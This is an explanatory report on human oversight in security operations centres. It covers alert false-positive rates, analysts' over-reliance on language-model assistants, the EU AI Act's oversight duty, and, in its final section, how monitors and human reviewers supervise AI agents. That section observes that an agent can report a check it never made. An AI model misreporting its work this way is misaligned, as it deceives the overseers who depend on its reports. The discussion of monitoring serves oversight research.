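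In a later study, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. The South Florida analysts, who kept more of their AI assistant's drafts after rewriting its instructions, may have reacted similarly.

### The attacks nobody flagged

In medicine, verification bias arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. The doctors learn which positive results were wrong but rarely find the sick patients who tested negative. Analysts are in much the same position because they investigate alerts. They see harmless ones every day but hear of an unflagged attack only if somebody else discovers it.

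The Illinois data give some idea of what network alerts miss. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, the alerts led the SOC to seven, and account owners or other outside sources discovered the other four. The alerts did worst against low-volume activity, such as stealing a few credentials or sending a small number of phishing emails. The 11 include only attacks that somebody eventually found.

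An analyst could therefore reasonably conclude from experience that the tool's main fault is false alarms, even though its missed attacks do more harm. The Oak Ridge tests produced few false alarms but left about half the malware undetected, which suggests the same imbalance.

The absence of an alert is still reassuring about any single event. If a detector catches half of the 100 attacks in a million events, an event without an alert has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack. Axelsson noticed that this chance is low almost regardless of how good the detector is, because attacks are so rare. But the SOC has still missed 50 attacks. Checking every event without an alert would be absurd, so the SOC has to search for signs of intrusion in other ways and learn from the attacks it hears about. After an intruder used the Illinois SOC's computers to mine cryptocurrency without setting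 off an alert, the SOC wrote a new rule that later caught another case.

Dismissing alerts unread also biases the record of how often they are right. Suppose a SOC receives 200 alerts, 8 of them real, and its analysts investigate a random half and close the rest as benign. They will find about four attacks, so their records will show a precision of about 2 percent instead of 4. A manager who reads those records will think the alerts are half as valuable as they are, and may decide that the team can safely dismiss even more.

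### Re-verifying, overriding and dismissing

Re-verifying is the easiest of the three responses to defend. With a precision near 1 percent, a bare "malicious" verdict is too weak to justify shutting down a server, but it does justify spending $20 to find out more. Analysts can still check too much. A check is useful only if it could change what the analyst does, and it isn't worth spending $20 to avoid a needless password reset that would cost an employee $5 of time, so the analyst should reset the password at once. When ransomware may be spreading, the analyst should likewise isolate a laptop first and investigate afterward.

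Overriding a verdict is rational when the analyst has evidence about the specific event that makes ignoring the verdict less harmful, in expectation, than acting on it. For example, confirming that a flagged transfer matches the nightly backup schedule can justify an override. General distrust of machine learning can't justify one, because it doesn't help the analyst distinguish a harmless event from an attack. Since analysts are often wrong and can't always tell when, a security operations center should also check a sample of overrides before making them standing policy.

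Dismissal is the hardest response to defend for a single alert, but every large SOC has to dismiss some alerts. At $20 each, checking all 14.4 million Illinois alerts would have cost about $289 million, or $96 million for each successful attack. The SOC couldn't sensibly have done that, but it could decide which kinds of alert to leave unread, estimate what an attack hidden among them would cost, investigate a random sample, and watch for sudden changes, such as one server setting off 1,100 alerts in a night. An analyst who closes an alert only because the last fifty looked the same has taken none of these steps, even if the alert turns out to be harmless.

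## Have language-model assistants turned distrust into over-reliance?

Some SOC staff now see over-reliance on language models as a serious risk, and a few admit to skipping checks, but there is little evidence of how often analysts accept a wrong answer from one. In the most detailed record of use, analysts mostly asked for help with reading commands and writing reports, but the record doesn't show whether they checked the answers.

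### From chasing ghosts to missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red-team members, and six SOC managers or security chiefs. All had used language models, so the sample leaves out anyone who had refused to use them.

The interviews averaged 79 minutes. Participants listed possible uses for a language model and placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility. They drew an ideal workflow that included a model, then argued against their own design. Finally, the researchers gave them five risks to rate: hallucination (inaccurate or invented output), bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data, and over-reliance.

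Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. Since the researchers chose the five risks, the ratings show only how over-reliance compares with the other four. Many participants also brought up a risk that wasn't on the list, attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read.

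Most participants rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents, and thought them much better suited to writing reports. One exception was an analyst whose SOC had built an application to examine more than 300 phishing emails that had got past its spam filters. The analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by the results.

Many interviewees wanted to adopt the models despite their concerns. They argued that defenders have to keep pace with attackers, and some expected companies that adopted early to gain an advantage. One engineer called the pressure to adopt "immense". Another engineer's SOC was still testing a model for report writing at the time of the interview and wasn't sure the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the SOC was using it in production.

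One security chief said of the change in concern, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The ghosts are false alarms, which waste analysts' time. An analyst misses an attack by accepting a model's mistaken "benign" verdict, which leaves the attacker in the network. The remark is better evidence of what this chief fears than of what has happened, because the paper gives no count of attacks missed this way. The interviewers had asked about the risks of language models. If they had asked about alerts in general, the same people might still have complained mostly about false alarms.

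The participants' preference for models that lean toward false positives would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would also bring back the ghosts.

### Seven suspected causes

Participants mostly attributed over-reliance to human factors, which Thurner and colleagues sorted into seven groups. The table lists participants' opinions, and the researchers didn't measure any of these effects.

| Factor | What participants believed |
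|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about the subject trust automated suggestions more than senior staff do |
| Familiarization | Constant use weakens people's ability to check independently |
| Normalization | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less capacity for critical evaluation |
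| Presentation bias | A model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system |

Six of these factors could affect the use of almost any tool, including one that shows only a score. Presentation bias is more specific to language models. An analyst who sees only a score of 91 has to open the logs to learn more, but one who reads three sensible paragraphs on why a transfer is probably a backup may feel that somebody has already looked into it.

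Many participants nevertheless wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its output, though citations help only if someone opens the sources. One engineer objected that a model can reason persuasively and still be wrong, and an analyst warned that its citations aren't always reliable.

Normalization seems especially plausible because people get so little practice at finding a good model's mistakes. If one draft in ten is wrong, an analyst who checks 20 drafts a day will find two mistakes a day and have an obvious reason to keep checking. If one in 200 is wrong, the same analyst will find a mistake about every ten working days. Checking will start to feel pointless, even though a SOC that handles 200 drafts a day would still receive one wrong draft a day on average. A model that is nearly always right may therefore be harder to supervise than one that is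 often wrong, although, as an engineer in the study pointed out, over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made errors.

Participants also did not use all the safeguards they recommended. Nearly all of them mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, but only one reported using it. Human review was more common, and one engineer said experienced colleagues cross-checked the model's output by hand. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they checked, so they may have skipped more checks than the few they admitted to.

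### What analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a managed security provider, and had volunteered for the pilot. More than half were in the most junior regular grade, which does the first triage of alerts.

In about 31 percent of the queries, analysts asked for help with commands, usually for an explanation of what one did. Another 22 percent were about writing or editing text, such as an incident description, and 11 percent were about code, scripts or search patterns. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 57 percent had only two. An analyst might ask about one command and then a related one, or ask for a better version of a paragraph and then a shorter one.

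Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first few months to more than 30 in early 2024, but it varied widely among analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 fell into the low-usage group. The growth shows that some analysts found the model useful enough to keep using it, but it doesn't show whether they trusted it too much.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of data and made the decisions themselves. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* likewise reports that analysts kept the "key judgement calls". This probably describes what they asked for accurately, but the setup made other uses difficult. The model had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from submitting confidential data, so they could rarely have given it enough information to judge a customer's alert.

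The researchers also classified the analysts' questions but did not systematically classify the model's answers. In the answers about commands that they examined, the model often inferred the command's purpose and pointed out suspicious behavior. An analyst who asks what a command does and is told that it seems to be an attempt to log in without a password has received much of a verdict without asking for one. It is unknown whether analysts who received such answers then looked at the logs.

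Newer assistants can look up the evidence and draft the verdict themselves. The South Florida analysts changed a third of their assistant's draft verdicts, so they were hardly accepting them blindly. But they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts, though these may all have been correct.

Summarizing a finished investigation is a safer use. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested whether a model could write the final summary for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to a separate paper by Banstola and colleagues, summaries the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. Working with the model could save analysts effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent.

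An analyst who has just investigated an incident knows what the summary should contain and can notice if it fails to mention a stolen password, but an auditor reading it a month later probably can't. Someone reading a model's verdict on an uninvestigated alert is in much the same position as the auditor.

### Can an explanation make a wrong verdict more convincing?

A direct test of over-reliance would give analysts advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept the wrong advice. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) examined which explanations analysts say they trust. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, some of whom evaluated sample explanations written by a language model. The main study didn't ask participants to judge a set of right and wrong verdicts, so it can't show whether explanations led anyone to accept a wrong one.

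One warning sign is that participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One interviewee estimated that extra information that was 60 percent accurate could save analysts time almost 60 percent of the time, and that they would learn from experience when it did. This estimate leaves out the harm from the other 40 percent. If correct information saves five minutes and wrong information wastes ten, the analyst loses one minute per alert on average, before counting any missed attacks. Analysts will learn from experience only if they find out which answers were wrong.

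Rastogi and colleagues converted remarks from the interviews into trust scores from 1 to 5 and used them to draw a "Trust–Explainability curve". Trust is low when a tool gives no reason, rises with a short and relevant explanation, and falls again if the explanation is too detailed or confusing. The curve is a reasonable guide to what analysts find convincing, but a wrong explanation could convince them too.

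The paper also reports a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts using either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. With the adapted explanations, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the basic ones. The paper doesn't give the number of analysts. Matching the model's confidence is also a poor goal if that confidence is misplaced, because an analyst who completely trusted a mistaken verdict would count as a success if the model were 95 percent confident in it.

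Even a test that measured correct decisions could hide over-reliance. Suppose analysts see 40 verdicts, 30 right and 10 wrong, and accept 70 percent of each kind. They accept 21 right verdicts and reject 3 wrong ones, which makes 24 correct decisions. Now suppose explanations make every verdict more persuasive, and analysts accept 90 percent of each kind. They make 28 correct decisions but accept 9 wrong verdicts instead of 7. If the wrong verdicts are attacks labeled benign, the SOC may well be worse off.

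Singh and colleagues summarize broader research suggesting that AI advice can speed up decisions but may also increase over-reliance. Delaying the advice so that people think about the case first can reduce over-reliance, but it can also make them rely too little on good advice. In a SOC, the delay would also use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Junior analysts and lost skills

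Some of Thurner's participants argued that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output. Another common view was that the models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who benefit most from the models can't reliably spot their errors. One engineer was glad that juniors could now ask a model connected to a knowledge base, which left senior staff more time for important work. But senior staff may also stop hearing the questions that reveal what juniors have misunderstood.

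Rastogi and colleagues similarly found that several interviewees with more than three years' experience had less use for step-by-step guidance but thought it could be invaluable to newcomers. One compared an assistant that explains itself to a colleague talking to a junior analyst. A new analyst might well trust such an assistant as they would a colleague, whether or not its answers are reliable.

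These are opinions about who needs help, not evidence of who catches more mistakes. Singh and colleagues did not break down their results by seniority, partly to keep the analysts anonymous. Experience may not offer much protection, since it was a poor predictor of how well an analyst could explain a case in the test by Moosmann and colleagues. Thurner and colleagues propose comparing junior and senior analysts with and without a model's help and under time pressure.

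One analyst in the study worried that people would lose the skills needed to work without a model, asking, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The analyst predicted that the problem would become "exponentially worse" until SOCs could no longer function without the models. The study did not test anyone's skills over time.

An experienced analyst who stops tracing IP addresses by hand may get slower at it, but could probably relearn it fairly quickly. A new analyst who has never done it may not know that an address can move from a laptop to a phone within a few hours, and so may not notice when the assistant has identified the wrong machine.

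Analysts can also learn from language models. The security chief who spoke of missed attacks had deployed one to train new employees, especially at an office in India where turnover was high. It generated material for different skill levels, and the chief said onboarding had become much faster. At eSentire, some of the longer conversations with GPT-4 were about subjects such as how authentication works. Asking for such explanations can help people learn a skill, though it can also let them avoid learning it.

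The effect on skills probably also depends on which alerts the assistant takes over. In the experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who had trained with more threats later detected more threats. If an assistant handled most of the harmless alerts, attacks would make up a larger share of the alerts left for analysts. The analysts might get better at recognizing attacks but lose their sense of what is normal on the network.

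### How the same analyst can distrust and over-rely

People's opinions of a tool can be a poor guide to how they use it. One engineer in Thurner's study used language models daily but admitted to not fully understanding them. All but one of the 25 participants distrusted the companies that provide the models, yet 19 reported using the models through commercial cloud services in their SOCs. One security chief said that employees had even forwarded data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT.

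An analyst tired of false alarms has reason to doubt a "malicious" verdict and may welcome a "benign" one. But "benign" is an easy verdict to get right. A useless model that labeled all 200 of the invented SOC's alerts "benign" would be right 96 percent of the time. An analyst who investigated a random 20 of its verdicts, and could recognize every attack, would still have about a 42 percent chance of finding no mistakes. The analyst could then come to trust the model mainly because its verdicts matched their expectation of false alarms.

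Lack of time encourages analysts both to dismiss bare scores and to over-rely on written verdicts. When a tool gives only a score, the analyst has to investigate for perhaps 15 minutes or dismiss the alert. If it gives a written verdict instead, the analyst can spend two minutes reading and feel that they have dealt with the alert.

Whether over-reliance does more harm than the dismissal it replaces depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the invented SOC has time to investigate only 160 of its 200 alerts, leaves a random 40 unread, and recognizes four in five of the attacks it investigates. It misses about three of the eight attacks a day. If an assistant correctly identified seven of the eight, analysts who accepted all its verdicts without checking would miss only one. Careful checking would still help, because analysts who recognized four in five of the attacks the assistant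 missed would reduce the misses from one a day to one every five days. But if the assistant identified only four of the eight, analysts who accepted everything would miss four a day, more than the SOC would miss without it.

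## What do security operations centers show about human oversight of opaque AI?

Many laws and policies assume that an opaque system is safe enough if a person can review and overrule it. SOCs are a good place to test that assumption because analysts there overrule tools every day. Their experience suggests that people can catch a tool's mistakes if they can check the event themselves. But the SOCs that researchers have studied often gave analysts too little time to check and rarely told them whether an override had been right.

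In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once somebody reviews its output.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as "high-risk". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

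- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Each of these applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the resulting division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. For example, a vendor can add a warning about over-reliance to the dashboard, but only the SOC can decide how many alerts an analyst must close per hour.

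Most SOC tools are probably outside Article 14 anyway. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the act's Annex III, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that the infrastructure category excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. In an example close to a SOC's work, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies a system that monitors an energy grid's networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions as not high-risk. A system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions such as a shutdown is high-risk. A power company could therefore have two anomaly detectors that both raise alerts for a person to check, with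 the oversight duty applying to only one.

The exclusion has limits. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, for example in aviation or rail. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the guidance on regulated products names cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. Annex III also covers employment, so a company that used a security product's risk scores to evaluate its staff should probably take legal advice. According to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*, the Commission published its guidelines as a draft on May 19, 2026, and they are not strictly binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so vendors can't avoid the high-risk class by adding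 a human reviewer.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for regulated products. Under a weaker duty that already applies, any organization that uses AI in its work, including a SOC, must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

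European practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues disagreed about the law. One analyst was convinced there were no regulations "at all", while an engineer considered the regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation. Neither description fits the AI Act well, although the engineer may have been thinking of other laws, such as data protection law.

### Can people do what the policies require?

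*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment on a specific output, such as a judge's decision whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

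Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms. They tend to rely too much on an algorithm's advice, and policy documents that cite evidence about this usually share the worry. The second is that if overseers can't catch the errors, the policies create a false sense of security and make faulty algorithms look acceptable. They also let vendors and agencies shift the blame to low-level staff, much as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

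He proposes that government agencies, rather than let algorithms decide alone, first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If the evidence is missing, the agency shouldn't use the algorithm.

This remedy only partly fits a SOC. Judges decided bail for centuries without risk scores, but nobody can read 100,000 events a day, so a SOC that rejects a flawed detector may be left with no detection at all. Private companies also have no equivalent of democratic approval. A SOC can still choose how much authority to give a tool, and it could demand the kind of evidence Green calls for before it lets a product close alerts or relies on analysts to catch the product's mistakes.

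### Five things a reviewer needs

The findings from SOCs suggest that oversight depends on five conditions, and Article 14 covers them unevenly.

| What the reviewer needs | Does Article 14 require it? | Do SOCs provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence they can check | Partly, through the ability to interpret the output | Usually. Logs record the event even when the model is secret, though some are missing. |
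| Time to check it | Not explicitly | Often not. Many SOCs receive more alerts than they can investigate. |
| Authority to overrule | Yes | Usually for closing an alert. Analysts have less say over automatic actions and the vendor's model. |
| Incentives to overrule when that is right | No, only awareness of automation bias | Unevenly. Blame and performance measures can push analysts either way. |
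| Feedback on whether the override was right | No | Rarely, especially for alerts they closed. |

Article 14 doesn't mention workload, but a regulator could argue that a system isn't "effectively overseen", in the article's words, if the overseer has ten seconds per case. Green regards time pressure as a common problem. In remarks repeated by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

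SOC analysts have unusually good evidence for checking a model's verdicts. An analyst who doesn't understand a score of 91 can look up what the laptop did in the logs, which is often enough to tell whether the verdict was right. A judge with an opaque risk score can check the facts that went into it, but can't look up whether the defendant will commit a crime next year. Analysts' success at checking verdicts is therefore weak support for the idea that people can oversee systems that predict what someone will do.

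Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, because people rarely complain about a wrongly closed alert. Without feedback, a SOC can't tell whether the other four conditions are working. One security chief in Thurner's study said there is "no safe environment to see what happens" when an analyst blindly trusts a model, since the mistake may already have let an attacker in.

The South Florida study comes close to a best case for the first four conditions. Analysts had screenshots to check and the authority to change anything in the draft, and they were free to ignore the assistant. The researchers gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, to reduce the risk of errors getting through. Analysts changed a third of the verdicts, so their oversight was real.

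However, analysts rarely corrected the assistant as it worked. Banstola and colleagues found that they sent a message after their opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Analysts mostly took a draft nearly whole or rewrote much of it. Of the final reports, 59 had a similarity score of at least 95 percent, and 28 scored below 75 percent. Accepting a long draft in one go saves time, but the analyst may also accept a mistake in the middle of it.

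The researchers did not independently assess the assistant's accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the changes were improvements. They suggest redoing the tickets without the assistant to help find out. They consider the analysts' caution reassuring but point out that analysts used the assistant at their own risk, without official approval. The caution might fade if managers approved it. Toward the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

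### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes can leave a system less accurate, because reviewers also change verdicts that were right. Let *e* be the share of the tool's verdicts that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right verdicts that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After the review, the share of wrong verdicts is

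*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

This is lower than *e* only if

*r* / *s* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

If the tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one to improve accuracy. If the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who improves the first tool's results could therefore make the second tool's results worse.

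Radiologists have done badly by this measure in at least one experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82 and 46 percent. At these rates, review by the inexperienced group would reduce errors only if the suggestions were wrong more than about half the time, and review by the very experienced group only if they were wrong more than 28 percent of the time.

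*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison, which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, as triage does.

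People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. SOCs seldom know whether their analysts or their tools are more accurate, so they can't tell which of these results to expect.

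However, human review can make a system safer even when it makes the system less accurate. Suppose an assistant gives verdicts on the invented SOC's 200 alerts and gets 10 wrong. Analysts correct six of those but also change 5 percent of the 190 right verdicts, or about 10, so the number of wrong verdicts rises from 10 to about 14. If one of the six corrections stops a theft and the 10 new mistakes are needless escalations of 20 minutes each, the SOC has stopped the theft in exchange for a little over three hours of extra work. Experiments that count every error equally may not show this benefit.

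A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of a tool's errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. But two people who rely on the same clean reputation result will tend to make the same mistake. At 15 minutes an alert, a second review of all 200 alerts would also add 50 hours of work a day.

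The extra time is easier to justify when one decision affects many later ones. An analyst in Thurner's study said at least two people had to approve a response playbook before its release. The same rule would make sense for exclusions, since one bad exclusion can hide attacks for years.

### How far can the SOC evidence be applied elsewhere?

Some features of SOC work make oversight look harder than it is in other fields. Analysts face adversaries who try to look harmless, whereas tumors don't change in response to the software used to detect them. Attacks are also extremely rare among the events a SOC monitors, so analysts get far less practice at recognizing them than a loan reviewer, who sees many good and bad applications, gets at telling those apart.

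People in other fields can't always find out whether a verdict was correct either, but the problem is often smaller. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a cancer that a radiologist missed is often found later. A SOC may never find out about an intruder who copied some files and left. Courts have a different problem, because when a judge detains a defendant over a high risk score, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released.

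Other features make human oversight easier in SOCs than in most workplaces. Companies hire analysts to be suspicious, and most analysts have seen their tools fail many times. A welfare official may have neither the training to question a fraud score nor any record of past errors. If analysts with training and detailed logs still struggle to oversee their tools, people without those advantages will probably struggle more. That inference is reasonable but untested, because none of the SOC studies compared analysts with reviewers in another field.

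The SOC evidence is also subject to verification bias, because analysts mostly check what the system flags. It therefore shows much more about how people review alerts than about whether they can find what a system has missed. This problem doesn't arise where radiologists read every scan, but it would if the hospital let software clear the scans that look normal.

### Reviewing alerts about AI agents

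Supervising AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can be much like a SOC analyst's work. In one arrangement, a monitor, often another language model, reads a record of the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones for a person to review.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that flags nine of the 10, along with one in every thousand harmless actions, will raise about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1 percent of them about harmful actions. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A claim that humans review flagged actions is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how many alerts there were, what share were correct and how long they waited for review.

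Speed matters more when overseeing AI agents than in much SOC work. If an agent can delete a database in a second, a reviewer who opens the alert an hour later can only limit the damage. The company can make risky actions wait for approval, but a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

An AI developer has some advantages over a SOC that buys its detector. It can change the monitor, keep complete records of what the agents did, and add staged harmful actions to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. That would give reviewers the feedback most analysts lack. Reviewers would still need evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account, because a model can report a check it never made. South Florida's analysts wanted screenshots for the same reason.
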